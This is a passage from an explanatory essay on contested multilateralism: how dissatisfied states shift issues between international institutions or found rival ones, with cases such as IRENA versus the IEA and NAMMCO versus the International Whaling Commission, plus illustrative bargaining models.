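# Contested multilateralism: when dissatisfied states build rival institutions

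## What contested multilateralism is

Contested multilateralism is the use of one multilateral institution to challenge another. Multilateral institutions are standing arrangements among three or more states, such as the World Bank and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments do much of their business with one another through them. Each has rules about who may join, who decides and what members owe one another, and some government is always unhappy with those rules. A dissatisfied government can accept the institution as it is, press for reform if it is a member, or press for admission if it is not. It can also turn to another existing institution that suits it better, or found a new one with like-minded governments. Contested multilateralism covers these last two options.

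Morse and Keohane (2014) introduced the term in *Contested multilateralism*. They noticed that even strong states, when dissatisfied with an institution, often look for a different multilateral body, partly to gather supporters and money, and partly because a challenge looks more legitimate when many states back it. Observers who stress power politics tend to expect a strong state in this position to act alone or strike bilateral deals.

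### The definition and its two forms

Their definition has three criteria:

1. An issue area already has a multilateral institution with a mission, a set of rules and settled practices (the incumbent institution).
2. A coalition that is dissatisfied with the incumbent, whether or not its members belong to it, moves its activity to a different institution, which may be old or new.
3. The rules and practices of that other institution conflict with those of the incumbent, or significantly modify them.

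The requirement of conflicting rules usually decides whether a case counts as contested multilateralism. In 1991 a group of states founded the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, because they thought the World Bank and the United Nations could not finance such projects adequately. They then put the World Bank in charge of the fund's money and made UN agencies responsible for planning and studies. The fund overlapped with existing bodies, but it does not count as contested multilateralism because its founders were not challenging any existing rules. Stephen (2021), in *China's New Multilateral Institutions*, classifies new bodies by whether their functions add to or rival those of existing ones, and by whether they serve the same social purposes. The resulting categories (complementary, divergent, substitutive and competing) help show why not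 every new organisation should be counted as a challenge.

Morse and Keohane's definition doesn't specify how much change "significantly modify" requires. For example, a new bank might copy an older bank's lending standards and change only who holds the votes. That might count as a significant change if one compares the banks' voting rules, but not if one compares their lending standards.

In regime shifting, the coalition moves an issue to another existing institution whose mandate or voting rules suit the coalition better. Rich countries did this when they took patent rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote, into the world trade talks. In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new institution. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2009 because they thought the International Energy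 Agency (IEA) favoured fossil fuels too much. A coalition may also try regime shifting first, then create a new institution if the results are unsatisfactory.

"Institution" has a broad sense here. The new institution can be a treaty, an organisation with a headquarters or an informal network with no secretariat. The challengers can include states, international organisations, charities and campaign groups.

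### Regime complexes

In this literature, a "regime" is the body of rules and agreements by which states govern an issue. A successful challenge usually leaves the issue with more than one regime. The result is a regime complex, which Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, define as an array of partially overlapping, nonhierarchical institutions that includes more than one international agreement or authority. Raustiala and David Victor coined the term in 2004.

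Alter and Raustiala rightly stress that there is no hierarchy among international institutions. When two rules conflict within a country, a court, a legislature or eventually an election can settle which one prevails. International institutions have no agreed way to do this. An article of the UN Charter places the Charter above other treaties, but other authorities can dispute that claim, as the European Court of Justice did in 2008. The Security Council had ordered UN members to freeze the assets of people on its terrorism list. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, sued in the European courts, and the Court struck down the regulation that applied the sanctions to him in the European Union because he had not had a proper chance to defend himself. No body stood above both the Court and the Council to decide which was right. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to receive appeals,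 strengthened the office in 2011, and took Kadi off the list in 2012.

Morse and Keohane classify the Kadi case as regime shifting led by an institution. They concede that it borders on plain non-compliance, because the Court arguably operates at a lower level than the Council rather than alongside it. It fits the category less well than their other examples, but it clearly shows what the absence of a hierarchy means in practice.

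### What the concept leaves out

Disputes within a single institution do not count as contested multilateralism. If the Security Council and the General Assembly pass conflicting resolutions, that is a disagreement inside the United Nations. If the World Trade Organization's appeal judges rule against the European Union, they are using authority that the organization's members already gave them. Bodies that an existing institution spins off do not count either.

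Two vaccine programmes illustrate the distinction, one falling just short of contested multilateralism and the other qualifying. In 1990 five organisations, among them UNICEF, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation, agreed to set up a Children's Vaccine Initiative because the World Health Organization (WHO) had split its own vaccine work between two poorly coordinated programmes. The WHO, also one of the five, resisted at first and then absorbed the initiative as a subordinate body. At that point, on Morse and Keohane's reading, the parties had avoided contested multilateralism. The initiative languished, its supporters tried to move it to the World Bank, and in 1999 the WHO announced that it would close it. The next year a coalition with heavy backing from the Gates Foundation created a vaccine alliance, GAVI, which does count as contested multilateralism. Much the same dissatisfaction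 lay behind both bodies, but the challengers had moved their effort outside the WHO.

The concept also excludes unilateral and bilateral action. A state that breaks a rule it dislikes, or signs a series of two-party treaties to get round it, is contesting the institution but not through another multilateral one. States often combine these approaches with multilateral action, as the United States did when it pursued bilateral patent agreements alongside the multilateral one. The term does not cover hostility to multilateralism in general either, because the challengers accept multilateralism and object to a particular institution.

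Morse and Keohane say explicitly that they offer a description, not an explanatory theory. They hold that scholars must first identify a phenomenon clearly, then chart how its frequency changes, and only then explain it. They sketch the conditions that make a challenge possible but do not test them. Almost all their cases involve a challenge, so they cannot show how often dissatisfied states accept existing institutions instead. States may do so very often. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal, whose work on institutional choice Morse and Keohane discuss, set out to explain the "remarkable stability of the status quo".

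### Exit, voice and the question of motive

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice), and that complaints have more force when leaving is a credible option. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer applied this to treaties: a government that threatens to withdraw may get more of a hearing. Contested multilateralism seems to combine exit and voice, since a coalition that can turn to another institution can use that option to bargain within the original one.

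The categories of exit and voice fit imperfectly, as Morse and Keohane themselves point out, because challengers often withdraw some of their support from an institution but keep their seats. In the early 1990s donor governments lost patience with the WHO's narrowly medical approach to AIDS and began to send their money through bilateral channels. They then backed a separate UN programme, UNAIDS, which started work in 1996, but they stayed in the WHO throughout. The same happened in energy. By January 2013 the United States, which had resisted IRENA's creation, had signed up to it, along with all but two of the IEA's other members. Dual membership of this kind is neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's sense. Some challengers even mean to strengthen the existing institution. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration, said that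 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting states, was meant to strengthen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it supplements.

The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca (2016), in *Contested or competitive multilateralism?*, questioned what the concept adds to a literature already rich in accounts of fragmented, overlapping and competing regimes. *Coordination or conflict?* (Faude and Fuss 2020) also credits her with the point that research on overlapping institutions had neglected states' different motives for creating them. For example, the definition does not distinguish between a coalition that founds a development bank because it objects to loan conditions and one that does so because it wants more votes.

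Keohane and Morse (2016) responded in the same journal symposium with *Reply to critics*. They had already partly answered the charge of redundancy in the original paper, where they argued that terms such as "forum shopping" and "regime complexity" describe different aspects of one phenomenon, and that a common name lets scholars compare cases they had studied separately, from landmines to patents. They said less about motive, though they did record whether each challenge concerned rules, practices or an organisation's mission.

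Faude and Fuss distinguish three motives for contesting an institution. A state may dislike the institution's substantive rules and want a change of policy, dislike how it makes decisions and want more influence, or think existing arrangements cannot solve the problem and want something that works. They argue that only the first motive leads to open conflict over whose rules prevail, while the other two lead to coordination between the old body and the new. The categories are useful, but the prediction rests on three cases, one for each motive (IRENA, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Global Environment Facility), which Faude and Fuss present as plausibility probes rather than tests. States also tend to have several complaints at once, so an analyst has to judge which one dominated.

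In *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016) had made a related distinction between dissatisfaction with an institution's policies and dissatisfaction with its political order. Norway, Iceland and Greenland set up their own marine mammal commission in 1992 because they disliked a policy, the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on whaling. Britain objected to the political order of the European Economic Community, whose supranational institutions could exercise authority over member governments. In 1960 it took the lead in creating the European Free Trade Association, where governments kept that authority.

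### Three kinds of dissatisfied state

What a state can do to get what it wants depends a good deal on its position relative to the incumbent institution. The definition doesn't account for this, because it includes members and non-members alike.

Some states cannot get in. When Germany and its partners founded IRENA, only members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, could join the IEA, so China and India could not become members however much energy they used. A state facing this sort of exclusion has no vote with which to seek reform and no membership to give up, so Hirschman's scheme barely applies to it. Its choices are to lobby for admission, to do without, or to find or build something else. (The push for IRENA, it should be said, came from Germany, Denmark and Spain, all of them inside the IEA. Exclusion does not by itself produce a founder.)

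Other states are members but have too little say. China in the World Bank is the usual example; Faude and Fuss put its share of the votes at 4.45 per cent, far below its economic weight. Unlike an excluded state, an under-represented one can propose reforms, block some decisions, withhold money, threaten to leave, or found a rival institution while keeping its old seat.

Other states could join an institution but refuse because they object to its terms, as Britain did in 1960, at least with the supranational institutions. The United States has likewise stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and its response to one incident shows how a non-member can contest an institution. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel, the *So San*, and found Scud-type missiles aboard. Two days later it sailed on with the missiles, because international law gave nobody grounds to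 confiscate them. Under the convention, states may board a foreign ship on the high seas without the consent of the state whose flag it flies only in a few situations, such as piracy, and carrying missiles is not among them. The United States was badly placed to seek an amendment because its Senate had never ratified the treaty. In 2003 it and ten partner countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal network that, among other things, encouraged agreements with flag states to permit boarding in advance. The ten partners were parties to the convention, so the coalition challenging it included both members and a non-member.

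A state that declines an incumbent institution's terms of entry can join whenever it decides to accept them, and an offer of easier terms might persuade it. An excluded state can join only if the institution's members change their minds about admitting it. Easier terms of entry would not help an under-represented member, which accepted the terms long ago.

Morse and Keohane's cases do not settle what effect these differences have. They acknowledge that the challenging coalitions in these cases all consist of developed countries. They also expect a coalition of mainly weak states to achieve little more than symbolic protest, at least at first. So the evidence for the concept comes mostly from states with the means to build alternatives, and there is least evidence about poor or weak states that an institution excludes.

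Political scientists disagree about what dissatisfied states will do. One view is that they turn to rival institutions when members of the existing institution block reform and a workable alternative exists. A second is that outsiders mostly seek entry, even on terms they dislike, or else stay out, because a rival would give them less than the existing institution does. A third is that rising powers build new institutions whether or not the old ones make room for them. The disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and its supply chains, in December 2025, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. If the states with the most capable AI formed a closed club, those left outside might build a competing bloc, press for admission or go without, and the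 three views differ on how likely each response is.

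## The view that blocked reform leads to rival institutions

Founding an international institution is slow and expensive. Governments have to agree on a treaty, a budget, a headquarters and a way of voting, and the leaders behind it risk their time and reputations on a project that may fail. An existing institution can usually take on a new task for less. According to the first of the three views, a dissatisfied government will therefore try to change the institution it already has, and will go elsewhere only if that fails and it has an alternative. On this view, a rival institution results from a failed negotiation, and the question is why the two sides could not agree on a reform that would have suited both better.

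This view has an advantage over theories that explain rival institutions by dissatisfaction alone. Dissatisfaction with international institutions is widespread, but rivals are fairly rare, so those theories would predict far too many of them.

### Morse and Keohane's decision tree

Morse and Keohane set out the steps in a decision tree. It starts with a coalition that has tried to change an institution's policy by purely internal means and failed. What happens next depends on three questions:

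1. Does the coalition have an outside option, such as another institution it could use or the means to found one? If not, the incumbent carries on as before.
2. If so, do the incumbent's defenders believe the coalition will use it? If they don't, they have little reason to make concessions, and a challenge becomes possible.
3. If they do believe it, can anyone block the concessions? If nobody can, the incumbent adjusts and there is no challenge. If a veto player (a state, the institution's own bureaucracy or some other crucial actor) stops the adjustment, a challenge becomes possible.

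So one path ends in no change, one ends in reform, and two may lead to a rival institution. On those two paths, the coalition may instead decide that a new institution isn't worth the trouble, or move the issue to an existing one.

Sweden's trouble with the Security Council's terrorism list shows what it means to have no outside option. In 2002 Sweden asked the Council to remove three Somali-born Swedish citizens from the list, and three permanent members initially blocked the request. States that disliked the Council's procedure had no other body to turn to, and for years the Council made only minor changes. (Sweden did get the three names removed eventually, by negotiating with the United States. That helped the three men and left the rules as they were.)

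European courts later supplied the missing outside option, but the Council didn't take it seriously at first. In January 2008 an adviser to the European Court of Justice published an opinion in Yassin Kadi's favour. France and Britain, both permanent members of the Council, could have pushed for a better procedure before the Court ruled but didn't, and Morse and Keohane infer that an adverse ruling did not seem likely enough to act on. By 2011, after two adverse rulings, another plainly did seem likely enough. Until then, a name came off the list only if every member of the Council's sanctions committee agreed. The Council now gave the ombudsperson the power to recommend removals, which the committee could overrule only by unanimous agreement. By 2013 the new office had led to 26 removals and 3 refusals.

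The Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines, is closer to the veto path. In the mid-1990s the only treaty that regulated landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose provisions were very weak. European governments wanted stricter provisions but could not get them through the convention's review conferences. Supporters of a ban negotiated separately and signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997, over the opposition of the United States, China and Russia.

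The two causes of rival institutions often occur together. Morse and Keohane attribute the vaccine alliance GAVI both to resistance inside the World Health Organization and to the organization's failure to see how serious its critics were. Developing countries made a similar mistake about patents in the 1980s, when they expected the world trade talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods.

A coalition without an alternative has every reason to pretend it has one, so it makes the same threats as a coalition that does. As a result, the incumbent's defenders will sometimes dismiss a real threat.

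The tree is more useful for sorting past cases than for predicting new ones, because outside options and credibility are hard to observe in advance. If analysts infer that an outside option existed because a new institution appeared, or that it was missing because none appeared, their reasoning is circular. They need to measure the option independently, before anyone uses it. Morse and Keohane point to state power as one measure, since a coalition whose members have money and institutional leverage will find credible alternatives more easily than a coalition of weak states.

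### A bargaining model of challenger and defender

The tree leaves out how each side weighs its choices. *Your Place or Mine?* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, 2014) treats the problem as a bargain between two players. The challenger is a state dissatisfied with the institution that governments currently focus on for an issue, and the defender is a state that prefers that institution as it is. The challenger threatens to create a new institution, and the defender can respond by proposing to reform the old one. The challenger then either settles for the reform or carries out the threat.

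In their model, a state creates an overlapping institution when opposing interests have captured the existing one and the state faces intense domestic political pressure to abandon the status quo.

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to gain control of the agencies that regulate them. Van de Graaf (2013), in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, applies the idea to international institutions. He considers an institution captured when some group can influence who gets the institution's benefits and who bears its costs, and the institution appears impossible to change. The group may be states or private interests, such as firms and lobbyists. His argument also requires the dissatisfied side to perceive the capture.

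Capture makes the defender unwilling to offer worthwhile reform, and a challenger under domestic pressure is unwilling to continue without it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative and come from neither paper. They stand for how much each side values each outcome, all things considered.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 | 10 |
| Partial reform | 5 | 8 |
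| Rival institution | 4 | 5 |

The challenger's 4 is what remains after the cost of founding the rival. The rival is worth 7 to it, and founding costs 3.

It is easiest to begin at the end. If the defender refuses to reform, the challenger has to choose between 2 (putting up with things) and 4 (founding the rival), so it founds the rival. A defender who understands this knows that it can't keep its 10. Its real choice is between 8 with reform and 5 with a rival, so it offers the reform. The challenger compares 5 with 4 and accepts. No rival appears, even though the threat of one produced the reform. (This is awkward for anyone who studies the subject by counting new institutions, because the most successful threats don't leave one behind.)

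Now suppose that founding still costs 3 but the defender thinks it costs 6. The defender then believes a rival would be worth only 1 to the challenger, less than the status quo, and takes the threat for a bluff. It refuses to reform and expects to keep its 10. The challenger, who knows the true cost, founds the rival. This leaves the challenger with 4 and the defender with 5, when reform would have given them 5 and 8. Any estimate above 5 leads the defender to the same mistake, because at a founding cost of 5 the challenger would be indifferent between the rival and the status quo.

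The challenger could tell the defender that the cost is 3, but a challenger facing a cost of 6 would say the same thing. A step that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as pledging money or calling a founding conference, would be more convincing. But these are also the first steps in founding a rival institution, and by the time the defender is convinced, the challenger may not want to stop.

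A veto player produces the same result even when the defender misjudges nothing. Suppose the defender knows the true cost and wants to offer the reform, but the incumbent institution's rules require the consent of a third member, which refuses. Partial reform is then unavailable, so the challenger again chooses between 2 and 4 and builds the rival. The defender gets 5, even though it foresaw this outcome and was willing to make concessions to avoid it.

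The same numbers can represent Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's two conditions. Capture roughly corresponds to a case where the interests behind the defender oppose change so strongly that reform is worth only 4 to it. The defender will then prefer to let the challenger leave, which gives it 5. For domestic pressure, suppose founding the rival really does subtract 6 from the challenger's payoff, so that the rival is worth 1 to it. A challenger that values the status quo at 2 will stay. If voters and lobbies at home make the status quo so embarrassing that its value falls to 0, the challenger will found the rival.

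### Why support from other states may not matter

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf find that whether a challenger expects many other states to join does not affect how likely it is to found an institution in equilibrium, that is, once each side has taken the other's best response into account. This result of their model is surprising, because one would expect the prospect of many members to make creation more likely. They compare the result to models of deterrence.

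The usual reasoning in such models is roughly that a state with a visibly stronger army can demand more, but its opponent can see the army too and so has more reason to concede. The terms of the deal change, but the risk of war need not. In the illustrative example, suppose expected support from third states raises a rival institution's value to the challenger from 4 to 6 and cuts its value to the defender from 5 to 3. The partial reform, worth 5 to the challenger, is no longer enough. But both states would prefer a larger reform, worth 7 to the challenger and 6 to the defender, to a rival institution. The prospect of wide support has increased the reform the challenger requires without making a rival more likely.

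This reasoning assumes that both sides expect about the same amount of support and that the defender can concede more. If reform comes only as a fixed package, or a veto player blocks it, extra support could well lead the challenger to found a rival. The result is also hard to reconcile with Morse and Keohane's first question unless one assumes a minimum level of support. A coalition that would attract no other members and couldn't run a new institution alone has no outside option. Above that minimum, the number of expected joiners might indeed affect mainly the terms of a settlement.

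### Germany and the International Energy Agency

The founding of IRENA is the best-documented test of this view. While preparing for its founding in 2008, the German government argued that existing political structures often put renewable energy at a disadvantage. It thought the IEA's mandate was too broad for the agency to lead on renewables. It also complained that the IEA's analyses focused on large-scale energy supply and did not fully reflect the potential of renewables.

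Critics outside government put it more strongly. The Energy Watch Group, a network of politicians and scientists based in Germany, accused the IEA of blocking a global switch to renewables. Critics could cite IEA forecasts that had proved far too low. In 1998 the IEA predicted that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, a level it reached in 2004. In 2002 the IEA raised its forecast for 2020 to 104 gigawatts, which the world reached in the summer of 2008. Bad forecasts don't prove capture, since forecasters can be wrong about a fast-growing technology for many reasons. But Van de Graaf shows that German, Danish and Spanish interest groups saw the IEA as a lobby for fossil fuels and nuclear power, and his argument depends on that perception.

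Some of the people who held this view also stood to gain from a new agency. Seven of the ten largest wind turbine makers in 2007 were German, Danish or Spanish.

Much of the domestic pressure in Germany came from Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic member of parliament who called for an international solar energy agency in 1990. He took the idea to the UN Secretary-General, the US Senate and the European Commission, without success. In 2002 he put the demand into his party's election programme, and he and the Green politician Hans-Josef Fell then got a commitment to it into the coalition agreement. But when the German government hosted a renewables conference in Bonn in 2004, 154 governments adopted a declaration that didn't mention the agency.

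In January 2007 the government stopped seeking a consensus that would include everyone. Instead, it appointed three special ambassadors and canvassed governments one by one. The IEA's staff and the United States resisted. William Ramsay, the IEA's deputy executive director until 2008, told Van de Graaf that Washington "saw no reason to create another international organization" and regarded the plan as European posturing. On 26 January 2009 more than 120 delegations came to the founding conference in Bonn, and 75 states signed. Those that did not sign included the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa.

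This fits Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's two conditions well, as expected, since Van de Graaf's study of IRENA preceded the model and the paper uses energy as one of its cases. It fits less well with the idea that reform was tried first and failed. Van de Graaf reports that proposals to reform the IEA's governance or enlarge its renewable energy budget "were all defeated". But an official from one member state told him that IRENA's founders had "never really considered" reforming the IEA, whether for practical or ideological reasons. Both statements can be true if the people who proposed reforms were not the people who wanted a new agency. In that case, the founders had not tried and failed to reform the IEA before they created IRENA.

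A partnership on energy efficiency gives further reason to doubt that the IEA was closed to supporters of renewables. The G8 countries and several emerging economies created it at about the same time and housed it at the IEA's headquarters in Paris, but it had its own budget and did not answer to the IEA's governing board. Supporters of renewables could have sought the same arrangement, and some observers thought the practical obstacles would be easy to overcome. Scheer had also been campaigning since 1990, well before the forecasts that his allies complained about. Domestic politics seems to explain IRENA better than blocked reform does, and Van de Graaf himself calls the push for it partly a symbolic action taken for internal German reasons.

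The IEA made one concession before the founding conference. In September 2008, a few months after Germany formally presented its proposal, the IEA upgraded its renewable energy unit to a division with nine full-time analysts. If this was meant to prevent a rival agency, it was much too small. Van de Graaf is careful about claiming that the proposal caused the upgrade, and it would be hard to show that the IEA wouldn't have done the same anyway.

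### What happened when the opponents joined

Most of the absentees soon changed their minds. India ratified IRENA's statute in May 2010, Japan in July 2010, the United States in March 2011 and Britain in April 2012. In January 2013 China announced that it planned to join. The only IEA members still outside IRENA were Canada and Hungary.

Van de Graaf had expected something like this. Once a credible new institution exists, the states that opposed it can no longer keep the status quo they preferred, so they must choose whether to influence it from inside or watch from outside. Shortly before his death in 2010, Scheer complained that some countries seemed to have joined mainly to influence IRENA's programme while seeing little potential in renewables. In Ramsay's account, joining was also a fairly easy way for the Obama administration to show that its approach differed from that of George W.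 Bush. In January 2026, Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from IRENA, along with dozens of other international bodies.

The entry of so many states also shows that a rival's value to its founder can change a good deal, since a state that leaves an institution because others control it may not control the new one either. Germany wanted the headquarters in Bonn, and Scheer hoped to be the first director-general, but the members chose Abu Dhabi and a French official, Hélène Pelosse. The United Arab Emirates had offered $136 million over six years, compared with about $11 million from Germany. German officials suspected that France wanted the agency to promote all low-carbon energy, including nuclear power. Each member has one vote, and the assembly can't take a substantive decision if more than two members object.

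Third states therefore had a large influence on what IRENA became. The three special ambassadors suggest that the German government thought these states also mattered to whether it founded the agency, which is hard to reconcile with the model's result. But Germany may have wanted members to make the agency more useful, and been willing to go ahead with fewer. The case doesn't show which reading is right, because nobody observed what Germany would have done with, say, twenty signatures.

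IRENA was also a small commitment for its founders. Its core budget in 2012 was about $16 million, it can't bind its members, and it isn't a bank. Even so, it nearly ran out of money in 2010, when several members withheld promised contributions over what they saw as poor financial management, and the Emirates had to provide extra money. A state willing to found an agency this small might still hesitate over one that needed billions of dollars in capital.

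Relations between the IEA and IRENA have been much friendlier than the founding quarrel would suggest. Their heads signed a partnership agreement in January 2012 that included data collection, and the two agencies now publish a joint annual report with the World Bank and two other UN bodies on progress towards the UN's energy goal. A paper listed by ECPR (2022), a European association of political scientists, describes their overlap as "collaborative co-evolution" and contrasts it with the usual expectation that overlapping organisations will compete for resources and over policy. Faude and Fuss use IRENA as their case of open conflict, but the two descriptions may both be right about different years.

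### The North Atlantic whaling body

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf also examine whaling, where the claim that reform was blocked is easier to defend. The International Whaling Commission dates from 1946 and was meant both to conserve whales and to manage the whaling industry. As more of its members came to oppose whaling altogether, conservation displaced management of the industry. The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, which took effect in 1986, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Changing the commission's catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, so a little over a quarter of the voting members can block the whaling states and keep the moratorium in place indefinitely.

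In 1992 Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands created the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO). The case fits the model's two conditions reasonably well. In the whalers' view, opposing interests had taken over the International Whaling Commission, and coastal communities at home depended on hunting marine mammals.

But the new body did not give the challengers most of what reform would have given them, which is what a rival does in the model. Norway hunts whales commercially because it lodged a formal objection to the moratorium, which exempts it under the older commission's own rules, and it would have had that exemption without NAMMCO. Iceland went further and left the older commission in 1992, then came back ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. NAMMCO offered a friendlier setting for scientific and management advice, and some international company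 for states that had become very isolated. It also covers seals and walruses, which the older commission doesn't regulate. These benefits are real but modest compared with an end to the moratorium, which is still in force.

Here too the two organisations have learned to cooperate. In a statement to NAMMCO's council, the International Whaling Commission (2023) spoke of "a common mission of cetacean science and stewardship", welcomed increased communication between the two, and thanked NAMMCO members for taking part in its own recent meeting. A courtesy speech is weak evidence, but the practical link it describes is plausible because both bodies maintain tables of approved estimates of whale numbers.

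Japan wanted to resume commercial whaling for decades, failed to get the moratorium lifted and left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. It then hunted in its own waters without founding a global rival. NAMMCO's *Agreements & Governing Documents* lists a 2023 letter of intent with Japan on cooperation over particular projects. Japan's attempts at reform were blocked as clearly as Norway's, and Japan had far more money. It probably didn't found a rival because, once it had left, it could do much of what it wanted alone. A state in that position doesn't need another multilateral institution, and neither the tree nor the model clearly accounts for it.

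### Founders who were already members

IRENA's main founders were already members of the IEA. Norway belonged to the International Whaling Commission when it helped to found NAMMCO, as did Denmark, which represents Greenland and the Faroe Islands in the commission. These cases show what members do when they can't get their way. The theory fits members naturally because it begins with an attempt at internal reform, which only a member can make.

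The model can be adapted to a state that the incumbent institution won't admit by replacing reform with admission. The excluded state threatens to found a rival, and the members can respond by letting it in. In theory the logic is the same, and the excluded state might have more reason to carry out its threat, since it gets less from the status quo than a dissatisfied member does.

A barred state's threat to build a rival institution may be harder to believe than a member's. Germany could draw on decades of experience inside the IEA, and its Danish and Spanish partners knew the organisation equally well. A barred state may have only a rough idea of what the incumbent does well and what it would take to reproduce it. It also has no contributions to withhold while it bargains, whereas a member can withhold contributions or cooperation. Existing members may regard admission as a much larger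 concession than a reform, because a new member gets a say in everything the institution does from then on.

IRENA is limited evidence of how barred states behave. China, India and Brazil could not join the IEA, but none of them led the effort to build the alternative or signed at the founding conference. The United Arab Emirates, also barred from the IEA, became IRENA's host and most generous backer, but only after Germany, an IEA member, had spent years getting the agency started. The barred states with the most to gain left the early costs to Germany and then decided whether to join.

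## The view that outsiders seek entry or stay out

According to the second view, most outsiders behave much as the states barred from the IEA did. When a group of states controls an institution that others need, most of the others will try to join, even on terms they dislike, or will do without it. They rarely set up a rival, because it would take a lot of resources and probably give them less than the existing institution would.

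### Going it alone

In *Ruling the world* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that a state can voluntarily join an international institution without expecting to be better off than it was before the institution existed, contrary to what most accounts assume. If a few powerful states can set up the institution without the others, they can also end the situation the others were content with. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". The illustrative numbers below show how it works.

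| Situation | Founders | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Old status quo | 5 | 6 |
| New institution without the outsider | 6 | 2 |
| New institution with the outsider | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the founders invite the outsider to join. The outsider declines, because joining would give it 4 and the old arrangement gives it 6. The founders go ahead anyway, because they get 6 by themselves and only 5 under the old arrangement. The new institution harms the outsider, perhaps by drawing away its trade, so that staying out now gives it only 2. It therefore joins for 4 and ends up worse off than when it started, although nobody has threatened it. If the founders could get only 4 by themselves, they would need the outsider's agreement, and it could hold out for terms worth at least 6.

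Gruber's case in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) is the European Monetary System, which western European governments set up in 1979 to limit movements between their currencies. France and Germany wanted the system and could have run it alone. Italy and Britain preferred floating exchange rates, but not if their neighbours tied their currencies together anyway. In Gruber's account, Italy and Britain joined only to avoid being left behind, and would have stayed out if the old arrangement had still been available.

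Britain joined the European Monetary System in 1979 but kept the pound out of its central part, the exchange rate mechanism, until October 1990. Fear of being left behind may have brought the pound in, but only after eleven years. Currency markets forced both Britain and Italy out of the mechanism in September 1992.

Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, makes a similar argument about the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994. The United States had already signed a trade agreement with Canada, which put Mexico at a disadvantage, and Mexico asked for one of its own. Canada then had to join or watch Mexico get the same privileges on separate terms. Gruber says both governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement they accepted. That is a strong claim about Mexico, because its government also wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms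 hard for a successor to undo, which the old status quo could not have provided.

In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009), Gruber adds that states fairly comfortable with having no institution also get more say in designing one, presumably because they can wait. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance welcomed Gruber's insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power reasoning suggests they should resist, but did not accept his explanation of why such resistance has declined and institutions have multiplied.

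Gruber's reasoning implies that a state is more likely to found a rival if the members will not admit it on any terms. Suppose the outsider in the table could found a rival worth 3 to it. If the founders will admit it, it still joins, because membership is worth 4. If they refuse, it founds the rival, because being left out is worth only 2. The argument explains why states accept bad terms, so it applies to states that have been declining the terms of entry. If excluded states seldom found rivals, the reason must be that a rival is usually worth even less to them than being left out.

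### Why founding an institution comes last

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, give reasons to expect this. They argue that governments with a problem to solve consider four options in a fixed order:

1. Use: take the problem to the institution that normally handles it. When a new virus appears, governments turn to the World Health Organization.
2. Selection: choose among several existing institutions. The United States and Canada could take a trade dispute either to their regional agreement or to the World Trade Organization (WTO).
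3. Change: rewrite an institution's basic rules, as members of the European Union do when they revise its treaties.
4. Creation: found a new institution.

Jupille and his co-authors think that governments have a limited view of their alternatives, work forwards from the status quo and stop at the first option that is good enough. The bargaining model of challenger and defender assumes instead that each side looks ahead to every possible outcome and reasons backwards to its best move. On their account, governments look further only when an option falls below some minimum standard, and even then they prefer small steps. Later options take more resources and carry more risk, and a government knows the faults of an existing institution better than those of one that nobody has yet built. So it may put up with an existing institution even when a rival would serve it better. Governments are most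 likely to create an institution after a breakdown or a major crisis. The Second World War, for instance, preceded the founding of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO.

One of their cases shows how long it can take to create an institution. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were calling for a system to settle international trade disputes. The Mixed Courts of Egypt opened about a quarter of a century later, in 1876, after very long negotiations among the trading powers. Jupille and colleagues describe them as the first international tribunals for commercial disputes. The courts were very successful, deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year by the mid-1920s and lasting until 1949.

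The theory risks the same circularity as the decision tree in the first view unless analysts measure the minimum standard independently, for example from what governments said in private before they chose.

The list also fits members better than excluded states. Without a seat, an excluded state can't use the incumbent institution or vote to change it, so one might expect it to create a rival sooner. But it also has options that aren't on the list, such as following the incumbent's rules without belonging, asking for an exemption, or making a deal with individual members.

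### Starting small and admitting others later

Founders often have good reasons to keep others out at first. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom point out in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that many institutions begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually hope to have. Earlier research had focused on why states want to cooperate and paid little attention to how institutions set admission standards or the order in which they admit states.

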